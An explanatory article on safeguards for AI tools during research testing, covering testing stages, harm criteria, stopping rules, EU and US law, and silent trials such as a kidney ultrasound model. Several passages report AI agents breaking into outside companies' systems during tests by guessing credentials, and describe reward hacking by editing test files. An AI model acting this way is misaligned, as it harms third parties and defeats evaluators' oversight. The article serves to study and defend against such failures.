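# Safeguards Built into AI Tools During Research Testing

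## What research testing is and how an AI tool can do harm before release

Research testing is any use of an AI tool to study or improve it before release. It includes the training runs that produce a model, the evaluations that measure it, trials with patients or other participants, and trial use inside the company that built it. Deployment means making the tool available to its intended users outside a study. A tool can harm people well before deployment because, during testing, it may already be advising a nurse, talking with a patient or running commands on a computer connected to the internet. A safeguard is a technical or human measure that prevents, detects, stops or limits such harm.

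### The stages of testing

A tool that people will use directly, such as a program that warns hospital staff when a patient is at risk of sepsis, usually goes through five stages. Developers first run it on stored records, where they already know the outcomes and nobody's care depends on the result. In the second stage, a silent trial, the tool runs on live data but its outputs stay hidden from anyone making decisions. Staff or participants then start to use it while a trained safety supervisor watches and can interrupt the session. A controlled trial compares people who get the tool with people who do not, and release comes last. The reporting guidelines that medical researchers use roughly follow this order. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, match TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI to model development and silent validation,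 DECIDE-AI to early clinical use, and SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI to randomized trials.

The order is a convention, and hospitals do not always follow it to the end. Poursoltan and colleagues classify health tools by where the human check takes place. After the silent arrangement, they describe "human-in-the-loop" use, where a staff member reviews each output before any action; "human-on-the-loop" use, where the tool acts and staff review the action later; and automated use, where the tool acts and refers only cases that meet set criteria to staff. They warn that tools need not progress from one arrangement to the next, and that review before action may remain the right arrangement permanently for many applications. The difference matters greatly for safety because a check before the action can prevent an error, while a later check can only correct it. Checking only referred cases depends on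 the tool, or the rules around it, selecting the right ones.

A general AI model, one that can write, program and plan across many subjects, goes through a different series of stages: training, evaluation, internal use by the developer's own staff, limited access and release. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes much of this process from the developer's side. Staff write a usage policy, work with the training teams on how the model should behave, and test it before release for breaches of the policy, dangerous capabilities and bias. After release, automated classifiers look for misuse in real time and analysts study patterns across accounts. The account leaves out the internal use stage, which can be long. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available inside the company for six months before releasing it to the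 public.

Limited access falls between testing and deployment. In June 2026 OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, and Anthropic reopened its Mythos 5 model to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Although the people with access were customers, OpenAI described its limited release as a testing period on the way to broader availability, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

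Developers do not always make a clear transition from one stage to the next. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that its developer assesses in January, then retrains daily, connects to new tools and fits into new workflows throughout February. By March it may be a substantially different system, although no single change looked important. People can come to rely on an experimental model in their everyday work just as gradually, without anyone deciding to deploy it.

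### Whom a test can harm

Study participants are the people an AI tool can most obviously harm before release. Clinical researchers record any harm to a participant during a study as an adverse event, whether or not the tool caused it, because the cause is often unclear at the time. Suppose a hospital tests a conversational system that phones patients after surgery. No clinician sits in on each call, so it may not be feasible to review every reply before the patient hears it, as Poursoltan and colleagues note. If a patient mentions chest pain and the system fails to pass the call to a nurse, the delay can injure the patient even if everything the system said was polite and accurate.

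An AI tool can also harm the people who act on its output. A clinician who approves an AI-drafted message with few edits may have found the draft good or may have stopped reading closely, and the edit log looks the same in both cases. If the draft leaves out a drug allergy and the clinician misses it, the mistake affects the patient's care and the clinician is responsible for it. Human review is also a weaker check than it sounds because reviewers make mistakes of their own. In a study of AI models extracting hospital quality measures, cited by Poursoltan and colleagues, human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the human abstractors.

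A test can harm people and organizations outside it when the tool is an agent, an AI model that takes actions with software tools over many steps. In September 2026 Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed login credentials, treating them as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). In July, Anthropic had disclosed that its models hacked into three organizations during testing, days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). Trial participants have normally signed a consent form and know whom to call, but a company affected by someone else's test has neither protection and may not know that a test is under way.

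### Four jobs for a safeguard

Preventing harm means blocking the ways it could happen before it does. Detecting it means noticing that something has gone wrong or is about to, which changes nothing by itself. Stopping harm means interrupting a session, an action or a whole study. Limiting it means making any harm that still occurs smaller or shorter.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching outside systems. A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reviews a model's reasoning, actions or network traffic and flags problems. Real-time monitoring can block an action before it happens, while after-the-fact monitoring reviews the records. A stop criterion is a condition, written down before the test, that requires someone to interrupt a session or halt the study.

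| Safeguard | Prevent | Detect | Stop | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Keeps outputs away from decisions | Shows errors against real outcomes | – | – |
| Safety supervisor | – | Notices trouble during a session | Interrupts the session | Gets help to the participant |
| Sandbox | Blocks routes to outside systems | – | – | Confines damage to the test environment |
| Monitor | – | Flags suspect reasoning, actions or traffic | Blocks the action, if it works in real time | Shortens an incident, if it works after the fact |
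| Stop criterion | – | – | Obliges someone to halt | Keeps further people from exposure |

Test designers have to combine safeguards because each one leaves gaps. A stop criterion, such as a rule to halt after a second serious injury, does not detect injuries, so it is useless if nobody reports the first. A sandbox does not alert testers to a gap in its own isolation. A combination of safeguards fails where one depends on another that is missing.

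Testing can detect harm, but mostly for the benefit of later users. Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic evaluated it and found that it could help people generate and distribute spam. Anthropic responded with new detection methods, an option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse, and protections against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. These measures protected the eventual customers. Protecting people who could be affected by the test itself is a separate task, and a developer can do one well while neglecting the other.

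### Why a test can be riskier than ordinary use

The most obvious reason an AI tool can do harm before release is that it is unproven. Nobody yet knows how often it fails in a particular hospital or on a particular kind of computer network, and the test is meant to find out. Even a good result can become outdated because of drift, which is a change in data, users or setting that makes a tool perform differently than it did when researchers tested it.

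With general models, the design of the tests is a further reason. A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do. If the model refuses a dangerous request, evaluators learn little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusal, so they often run these tests with the usual safeguards switched off. Kwon and Casper describe how much a company's internal versions can differ from the ones it sells. Customers get a model trained to refuse harmful requests, with added content filters and usage restrictions. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may give them permissions that no customer's copy has, such as reading the company's private code, writing to experimental code or launching training runs.

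Reward hacking is a separate hazard of training. It occurs when a model earns a high score in training or evaluation without doing the task as intended, for example by editing the test file so that its faulty program passes. In a sealed sandbox, this spoils the measurement. If the agent has internet access, the shortcut may involve someone else's computer.

Kwon and Casper explain that developers accept fewer safeguards internally because they control the environment and the users are employees rather than anonymous members of the public. This argument is reasonable for misuse, since a known employee is less likely than a stranger to ask for help with a weapon. It applies much less to an agent that takes an unexpected action during a legitimate task, because the risk hardly depends on who set the task. Internal work also lacks outside scrutiny, since the users who complain about a released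 model, the researchers who probe it and the journalists who write about it cannot see one that is used only inside the company.

Not every stage of testing is more dangerous than ordinary use. A silent trial is safer, because nobody uses the tool's output to make decisions. The risk is greatest where a tool can act or people rely on it, and where the safeguards planned for customers are missing.

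### Whether internal use counts as deployment

Much of the policy literature calls internal use "internal deployment". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. Kwon and Casper distinguish it from development by whether the system is already working and producing value. By that standard, asking a new model to write production code counts as internal deployment, even if the company still describes the model as under test. The choice of word matters because many legal duties begin at "deployment" or at "placing on the market".

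California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a transparency report only when outsiders get access. According to Kwon and Casper, both laws also require large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, review the assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, and send regulators a confidential summary every quarter. Neither law defines "extensively". A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would cover less. It counts a model as deployed only when the model leaves the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not apply to a system the company kept for itself.

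The EU AI Act does not expressly cover internal use, and whether it applies is disputed. Pistillo argues that it does, because the Act applies to providers that put an AI system "into service", which it defines to include supply "for own use" in the Union. A developer that gives an agent to staff in its EU office has arguably put a system into service. It is harder to argue that the Act covers the general-purpose model inside the agent, because such models are covered only once a provider places them on the market. However, Recital 97 in the Act's preamble treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff can do little with a model until someone connects it to tools, so most serious internal use would qualify.

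The law firm Weil draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same recital. It advises that the Act generally does not apply to a model in purely internal use, provided that the model is not essential to a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. These conditions narrow the exemption considerably. A model that sorts a company's invoices would be exempt, but it is hard to argue that a model that helps build the next commercial model is not essential to a product. Pistillo also observes that excluding internal general-purpose models would be odd, because the Act would then cover weaker internal systems but not the most capable ones. That is a good argument that the law should cover these models, but it is less decisive about whether the text does, which Pistillo treats as an open question.

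The Act has two exemptions for research. The first is for systems made and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo and Kwon and Casper all read it narrowly: it would cover a deliberately flawed model built for a safety experiment, but not a model that speeds up product development. The second excludes testing before a system goes on the market or into service, and it became an urgent issue after the summer's intrusions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that a Commission official agreed the Commission would not enforce the Act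 during testing, but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

Internal use and testing are also hard to separate in practice. OpenAI's own technical report found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites this finding in arguing that companies cannot assume in-house models are out of scope.

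The information regulators receive depends on whether a developer places its model on the market. If it does, the code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act requires the developer to supply a detailed report on the model's capabilities and evaluations. Kwon and Casper find that for a model that stays internal, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety process and notice of serious incidents after they happen. Drug companies, by contrast, must submit trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing.

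Some recent proposals would regulate the internal use of AI models without redefining "deployment." *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) would bar a developer from using a model internally, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days after it files a fingerprint of the model with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, accepts the wait but wants the developer to release the model to the public during it, arguing that this would help correct the model's behavior. annawang wants testing to come before a company's staff rely on an unproven model because they are the first people exposed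 to it. Patel is more worried about a model that only its maker has ever used.

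## Setting harm criteria and stopping rules before the test

The people running a test need to decide what counts as harm before the first session, because once events are reported, they have reasons to interpret them in the tool's favor. A team that has spent two years building a tool will find it easy to blame a patient's relapse on the illness. Planning takes five steps: listing the foreseeable harms, defining each one so that two observers would agree on whether it happened, deciding who looks for it and how often, setting the criterion for stopping the test, and naming the person with authority to stop it.

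### From a list of harms to a written rule

Listing harms is easier once the team has written down what the tool is for. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) recommends a short statement of what the tool does, for whom, in what setting, and which decisions nobody may base on its output. One example is a model that estimates high-school students' suicide risk for school counselors. A counselor may use the score to start a discreet conversation, but nobody may enter it in the student's official record or use it for discipline. Each prohibited use points to a foreseeable harm that the study team can list and look for, such as a school punishing a student because of the score.

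*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for studies that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. One lists the harms that investigators should specify in advance: skill atrophy, automation complacency (people stop checking the tool's work), over-reliance, de-skilling, workflow disruption, effects on equity and psychological effects. Investigators should measure these in both groups with the same instruments and report every harm they find, even if it is not statistically significant. They should also treat a higher dropout rate in one group as a possible sign of harm. Under another guideline, they should list the ways the tool could fail to help, such as its errors spreading into participants' work, and set criteria for detecting each one.

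Most of the harms on this list are changes in how people think and work. They may appear only after long use, or after the tool is gone, so a team that watches only for injuries will miss them. The guidelines are still a proposal, and nobody has tested whether following them improves studies.

The list also names categories without defining them. Two observers watching a nurse accept a recommendation could disagree about whether the nurse relied on it too much. They would probably agree if the plan defined over-reliance as following a recommendation that contradicts a test result open on the same screen. Birk, Kochhar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities* that mental health research has no consensus on how to identify and report adverse events, so researchers track worsening symptoms and mishandled crises inconsistently. Two trials of similar chatbots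 can therefore report different rates of harm only because the investigators counted differently.

Someone then has to look for the harm, but few studies plan for this. Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, reviewed 11 studies that compared AI tools for family doctors and other primary care staff with usual care or non-AI tools. Only two of the studies specified structured monitoring of adverse events beforehand, and both relied mainly on questionnaires or patient reports. One of the two tested a tool for choosing depression treatments and had patients fill in side-effect scales every week. Such scales can show that a drug disagrees with a patient, but the investigators found faults of a different kind in the software, where a link between pages was broken and the program compared questionnaire scores incorrectly.

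None of the 11 studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the tool or overrode it, so they cannot show whether anyone relied on it too much. Naye and colleagues found no severe adverse events attributable to the AI in the three studies that gave usable information on harms. This is weak evidence of safety because so few investigators were actively looking for harms.

A good stop criterion states a number, a period and a consequence. "Two serious injuries among the first 50 participants halt enrollment" leaves much less room for argument than a promise to stop if concerns arise. The randomized-trial guidelines call for stopping rules with numerical thresholds, but these thresholds concern data quality, such as implausibly fast answers and duplicate internet addresses. A team could follow that guideline fully and still have no rule for halting because participants are getting hurt. Uneven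 dropout is the one measure that helps monitor both data quality and harm to participants.

The plan must also name who can stop the test. Birk and colleagues warn that having a "human in the loop" can be little more than symbolic reassurance unless investigators state who is responsible, what that person can see, when they act and what authority they have to change care. For example, a research assistant may notice a crisis at two in the morning but be unable to intervene without the lead investigator's permission. More than one person or group can have the authority to stop. A participant can quit, a safety supervisor can end a session, and an independent board can halt the study. When Google's researchers tested AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot, they wrote four criteria for when the supervisor should end a session.

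### The bypass surgery protocol

*Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* (Salini, Ajee and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that puts most of these steps in writing. It involves 800 patients who have had coronary artery bypass surgery at a hospital in Kochi, India. Half receive standard care. The other half also wear a device that records their heart rhythm and use a chatbot called Smart CABGuard, which asks about their symptoms every day for about 24 days after they go home. The system sorts patients by risk and recommends how closely to follow each one, but nurses and doctors make the decisions. The investigators hope to halve the share of the hospital's bypass patients who return unexpectedly within 30 days, which is now 10.71%. They planned to recruit from August 2026 to September 2027.

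The tool has to pass several checks before the trial can start. Given one patient who was readmitted and one who was not, its risk score must rank the readmitted patient higher at least 70% of the time. Surgeons and nurses must score the chatbot's educational content at 80% or more, both for clarity and for how well it tells patients what to do. Patients' usability ratings must also reach 80%. The investigators then freeze the model, its prompts and its thresholds, and any later change needs ethics approval. Freezing the tool makes the safety data easier to interpret, because errors recorded before and after a change would come from different versions of the tool.

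The core of the safety plan is the definition of an AI performance error, which Salini and colleagues describe as a clinically important mismatch between the system's output and what happened to the patient. It counts as an error if the system issues no high-risk alert or recommendation to escalate in the 48 hours before a serious complication or unplanned readmission. Repeated high-risk alerts also count if there is no patient deterioration, device malfunction or new diagnosis.

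The 48-hour window is a good choice because anyone can check it against the system's records without deciding whether an alert would have saved the patient. The definition will also count complications that no system could have predicted, but the safety board can sort these out later, and over-counting is safer than under-counting. Treating false alarms as errors is also sensible. Naye and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians overrode more than half of medication alerts, and they note that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the number grows. Frequent false alarms may therefore make clinicians less likely to act on later warnings.

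The definition still has gaps. An alert 20 minutes before a cardiac arrest satisfies it just as well as one the day before. The protocol does not define how many alerts count as "repeated". Both kinds of error concern alerts, so neither covers the chatbot giving a patient wrong advice about a medicine.

Several people look for harm. If a patient misses the daily check-ins for 48 hours, the app sends reminders, and after 72 hours a nurse phones. Research staff also call the patients in standard care on about days 7, 14, 21 and 30 after surgery, so that the trial does not record more problems in the chatbot group merely because staff are in closer contact with it. Two clinicians who do not know which group a patient belongs to decide independently whether each event was an unplanned readmission, and they consult a third if they disagree. The protocol thus applies the two-observer test to its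 main outcome, but the clinicians do not formally judge why the patient was readmitted.

The data safety monitoring board, an independent committee that sees the results for each group while the trial is running, makes that judgment. It meets when enrollment reaches 25%, 50% and 75% of the target, or 200, 400 and 600 patients. It also holds an earlier review once the first 15 participants have completed their 30 days. If that review finds serious, unanticipated harm that the intervention probably or definitely caused, the board will recommend suspending the chatbot arm and start an urgent review of the protocol. The investigators' example is death or life-threatening deterioration in two or more participants because of delayed or inappropriate AI-guided triage.

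Only about half of the first 15 participants will have used the chatbot. Two such cases would be roughly a quarter of its users, so by that standard the early review would detect only an extremely harmful tool. To recruit 800 people in 14 months, the investigators must also enroll about 57 a month. Unless they pause enrollment, dozens more patients will have joined before the board has complete data on the first 15.

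A broader rule covers part of this gap by requiring an immediate review, and a temporary suspension if necessary, after any safety signal attributable to the AI or the heart monitor. But this rule also depends on someone deciding that the AI caused the problem, which the board will have to work out largely from incident forms. At the early review, the board can only recommend suspension, and the published protocol does not name who must act on that recommendation.

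Separate rules apply to individual patients. Staff can pause or end the digital part of a patient's care if the patient asks, ignores the chatbot for more than seven days in a row, cannot tolerate the device, or has a major technical failure that nobody can fix within 72 hours. Usual follow-up continues in every case.

### Ethics review in three stages

In the United States, an ethics committee called an institutional review board (IRB) examines plans like this one. Many boards review AI projects the same way whether they involve old records or live patients. Eto and colleagues propose matching the review to how close the tool is to affecting people.

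In Stage 1, researchers train the system on existing data and nobody sees its advice. The board focuses on consent, privacy, whether the data represent the people the tool is meant for, and whether the science is sound. It should also stop researchers from claiming that the tool works in practice, since they have shown only that it can find patterns in past data. In Stage 2, people review and rate the outputs but may not act on them. The board's approval letter should spell out the controls that keep outputs from influencing real decisions, such as a ban on entering them in medical or school records. In Stage 3, the outputs influence what happens to people, and the board applies its strictest review.

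A Stage 3 study needs a monitoring plan that specifies four things:

- which measures of performance, safety and equity the team will track
- how often it will check them
- who reviews the results and takes corrective action
- which thresholds trigger a change to the tool, a suspension or the end of the study

The bypass protocol does fairly well by this standard. It defines errors, sets a review schedule, appoints a board and gives at least one threshold. It is weaker on equity. Salini and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a smartphone may exclude some patients, but they do not plan to compare the AI's error rates by sex, age or language among participants.

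Eto and colleagues also want participants and staff to be able to override the AI without penalty, and they want a plan for switching it off if the study ends early. Suspending the chatbot could itself cause harm unless a nurse takes over, because a patient who expects a daily check-in may assume that silence means all is well.

At least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted the framework, and reviewers report feeling more confident when they use it. There is no evidence yet that it reduces harm to participants. Eto and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier set of AI questions piloted at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where researchers measured how easy reviewers found the questions but not whether the questions protected anyone.

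### What the law requires before a test with people

Two sets of US rules matter most. The Common Rule covers research with people that federal agencies conduct or fund. An IRB must find that the researchers have minimized the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. Participants must normally give informed consent. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules for studies of medical products, whoever pays for them. If the AI tool is a medical device, the board must consider how much risk the study poses. For a significant-risk device, the sponsor usually needs approval from both the FDA and the board before enrolling anyone. Eto and colleagues want boards to decide whether a clinical tool is a device in Stage 2, before it can affect care. A company that uses its own money to test a general-purpose chatbot on volunteers may fall outside both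 sets of rules.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts testing before release from the Act, but not testing in real-world conditions. *Article 60* sets the terms for real-world tests of high-risk systems. It originally covered only the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended it to AI in products that certain EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Existing rules on testing those products still apply. Under the new *Article 60a*, member states may also allow real-world tests of AI in another group of products, such as cars and aircraft, if they first adopt a framework for these tests.

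Under Article 60, a provider must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the provider may go ahead unless national law requires explicit approval. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it once by another six. People with suitable training and authority must oversee the test, and they must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This power helps more when the system gives bad advice than when it gives none, because overseers have nothing to reverse if a triage tool raises no alarm while a patient deteriorates.

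Article 60 also sets a stopping rule. After a serious incident, the provider must take immediate measures to reduce the danger. If it fails to do so, it must suspend the test until it has taken them, or end the test. The provider must also have a procedure for recalling the system promptly. It is liable under EU and national law for damage the test causes.

Article 61 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires the provider to tell participants, before they consent, about the test's purpose, conditions and expected length, and any inconvenience it may cause them. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved.

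Providers have a strong reason to meet these conditions. Under the EU AI Act, a real-world test counts as a release unless the provider meets all the requirements of Article 60 or those for a regulatory sandbox, a testing scheme that authorities supervise. A company that skips approval could therefore be treated in law as having already put its system on the market or into service.

As *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* explains, the Omnibus postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months for Annex III uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for regulated products, to 2 August 2028. The testing rules were not delayed and have applied since 2 August 2026. The odd result appears to be that a company now needs approval to test a hiring tool on real applicants but does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements to sell one.

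All of these rules are designed mainly to protect participants, not outside companies whose servers an AI agent might enter during an evaluation. The agent's developer can still follow the same five steps. It could define harm as any successful login to a system outside an approved list, have software check continuously for such logins, end the run at the first one, and give the engineer on duty the authority to keep it stopped.

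### Harms that nobody listed

Strict criteria cover only the harms that investigators have thought of, and a list may make matters worse if staff start to assume that anything missing from it is safe. This is a serious concern with conversational AI. Birk and colleagues note that chatbots vary more in their behavior than older digital tools, and that harm can build up slowly over long conversations as a user becomes attached to the chatbot. They also discuss "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions and related problems that arise in conversations with chatbots, which few investigators would have listed as a harm a few years ago.

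Relying on judgment alone would be worse, because people with a stake in the result would then also decide how to respond to foreseeable harms. A written threshold is most useful when the people running a study would prefer to continue. Industry funded five of the 11 studies that Naye and colleagues reviewed, and investigators declared a conflict of interest in five.

A better plan keeps the strict criteria and adds an open-ended one that sends any serious event the plan does not list to an independent reviewer, whether or not anyone thinks the tool caused it. The FDA's device rules similarly require a sponsor to evaluate any serious problem associated with the device if the study plan did not anticipate it, and to end the study, or the dangerous part of it, if the risk to participants is unreasonable. The bypass trial's rule on safety signals is narrower. It applies only to signals attributable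 to the AI system or the heart monitor, but the cause of a new kind of harm may take the longest to establish.

A planned pause helps reviewers find problems that nobody reports as serious events. The team stops enrolling at a point fixed in advance, and reviewers read conversations, complaints and reasons for dropping out, as well as counting the harms on the list. Pausing the bypass trial until the first 15 patients had completed their 30 days would add a little over a month to a 14-month recruitment period. That delay seems reasonable when nobody has used the chatbot on this scale before.

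Neither measure can reveal harm that appears only after the test ends. Patients in the bypass trial use the chatbot for less than a month, and a real-world test under the EU rules must end within a year. To find out whether nurses have lost skills by relying on an AI tool, investigators would have to test them again after taking the tool away.

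## Running the tool silently on live data

Once a team has written its criteria for harm, it can start a silent (or shadow) trial, in which the tool runs on live data with its outputs hidden. Tests on stored records cannot replace this step because developers have usually cleaned those records and chosen which cases to include. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) recounts that hospitals across the United States were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when an outside evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis.

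### From a live feed to a decision

The team first freezes the tool and connects it to the data it would receive in practice. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) recommends using this period to measure how much data is missing, whether the data are drifting, how long the tool takes and how often it would raise an alert. Such problems can make an accurate tool useless. In a three-month silent trial of software that looks for broken ribs on chest X-rays, at an emergency department in Taipei, an overloaded graphics processor stopped the system for 14 days. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,610 imaging studies arrived during the outage. Had the software been in clinical use, doctors who relied on it might have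 taken the lack of a flag to mean that no ribs were broken.

Testers usually hide the outputs by storing them where the care team cannot open them. An agent needs stricter controls because ordering a blood test, for example, changes the patient's care even if nobody reads the agent's reasoning. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (2026) therefore describes a silent mode that also keeps the agent from altering anything in the clinical system. Testers can log and block any order the agent tries to place.

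Someone who has not seen the outputs then records what happened to each patient. The team compares the outputs with these outcomes, first for everyone and then for subgroups, such as boys and girls or patients scanned on different machines. It also helps to break the results down by date, because a single average could hide a steady decline. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports the model's monthly results for 1,052 admissions over six months.

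If the team finds a fault, it repairs the tool and repeats the trial on new patients. Repeating it on the same patients would prove little, because the team could have adjusted the tool to fit their cases. Finally, the team decides whether to let people use the tool. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) argues that the protocol should also specify in advance how to make this decision. For example, if the tool performs worse for one group of patients, the team might have to modify it, restrict its use, monitor it more closely or abandon it.

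### The kidney model that flagged every scan

Some infants have hydronephrosis, a swelling of one or both kidneys that occurs when urine does not drain properly. It often goes away by itself, but some children have an obstruction that needs surgery. To find these children, doctors repeat ultrasounds every three to six months, typically for several years. They may also order a more invasive test with a radioactive tracer, a needle in a vein and a catheter. Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto built a model to predict from an early ultrasound which kidneys would need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened when they ran it on new patients.

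Their main measure was the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. The bypass surgery trial's 70% requirement for its risk score used the same measure.

The AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases, so to use the scores, the team also needs a cutoff above which a kidney counts as obstructed. Sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model flags at that cutoff, and specificity is the share of unobstructed kidneys that it does not flag. Kwong and colleagues aimed for 90% sensitivity because missing an obstruction would be especially harmful.

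The model had an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69% on stored images that the team had held back from training. The silent trial ran from August to December 2020 and covered 523 kidneys, with repeat scans counted separately. In the trial, the AUC fell to 0.50. Sensitivity rose to 100% and specificity fell to 0% because the model flagged all 136 obstructed kidneys and all 387 of the others.

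If this version had guided care, every family would have been told that their child's kidney was probably obstructed. Some infants could have had the invasive test unnecessarily, and a surgeon who trusted the model might have operated on a kidney that would have recovered without surgery. The harm would probably have been limited, because clinicians would soon have noticed that the model gave the same answer for every child. A model that was only somewhat worse than before, wrongly flagging half of the healthy kidneys instead of a third, could have misled them for much longer.

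The team found three differences between the old data and the new. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks instead of 61. A larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42% compared with 36%. The image files also looked different, even after the same cropping and adjustment. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When they converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUC jumped to about 0.85.

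| Version of the model | Data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Stored images | 0.90 |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 |
| Images re-saved as JPEGs | First silent trial | 0.84 |
| Images re-saved as JPEGs, plus age and side | First silent trial | 0.85 |
| Retrained, images only | Second silent trial | 0.92 |
| Retrained, plus age and side | Second silent trial | 0.91 |

The file format was the decisive fault. JPEG compression discards detail and leaves faint patterns in an image, and the model had presumably come to depend on those patterns. The shifts in age and side were real and plausible causes, but a team that stopped looking there would have kept a broken model. The model that ignored both age and side did just as well in the end.

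Kwong and colleagues report AUCs of 0.85 and 0.91 for the corrected model on two datasets. They had used the first dataset to find the fault, so the 0.85 shows that the repair worked on the cases that prompted it. Only the second silent trial tested the model on patients whose data had not been used to fix it, so it is a little generous to describe the model as robust across two independent datasets, as the paper does.

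The subgroup results were also good, with sensitivity above 90% whatever the child's sex, postal code, affected side or ultrasound machine. Specificity varied much more, and the team reports only that it stayed above 50% in every group. In a group near that floor, the model would wrongly flag almost half of the healthy kidneys. The outcome measure is also a problem, because the team counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery. The decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgment and the family's wishes, so a model can score well by predicting what surgeons do, including their mistakes.

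### Why live results differ from stored ones

The rib-fracture software also did worse on live data, partly because fractures were much rarer there. On stored X-rays, nearly all of which showed a fracture, about 97% of its flags were correct, compared with 24% in the emergency department. Radiologists there found broken ribs in 2.8% of cases, or 28 in every 1,000. At its measured sensitivity and specificity, the software would find about 21 of those 28 and wrongly flag about 65 of the other 972 people, so roughly three flags in four would be false. Testing on a collection full of fractures would not reveal this high rate of false flags.

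Sensitivity also fell, from about 90% to 75%, which rarity does not explain. Huang and colleagues suspect that their earlier test was too easy because they had split the stored X-rays by image rather than by patient. Similar X-rays of the same person could have ended up in both the training and validation sets.

Some tools stay accurate on live data. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, tested a sepsis predictor that uses a language model to read clinical notes when the patient's other data leave the risk unclear. Its sensitivity was 72.1% on stored cases and 70.8% on 754 later visits to two emergency departments in San Diego. The share of its alarms that were correct rose slightly, from 52.9% to 58.2%. Nobody could have predicted this result or the kidney model's complete loss of accuracy.

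### What clinicians add when no record holds the answer

Kwong and colleagues could check their model against a clear event, because a child either had surgery or did not. In intensive care, a team may want to predict something vaguer, such as whether a patient is getting worse. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) sets out a protocol for such a model in a 42-bed children's intensive care unit, also at the Hospital for Sick Children. The model updates its estimate of each patient's risk every minute from signals such as heart rate and oxygen level.

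The developers had trained the tool on cardiac arrests, but children deteriorate in many other ways. When a high score was not followed by an arrest, the records do not reliably show whether it was a false alarm or whether a nurse noticed the danger and prevented the arrest.

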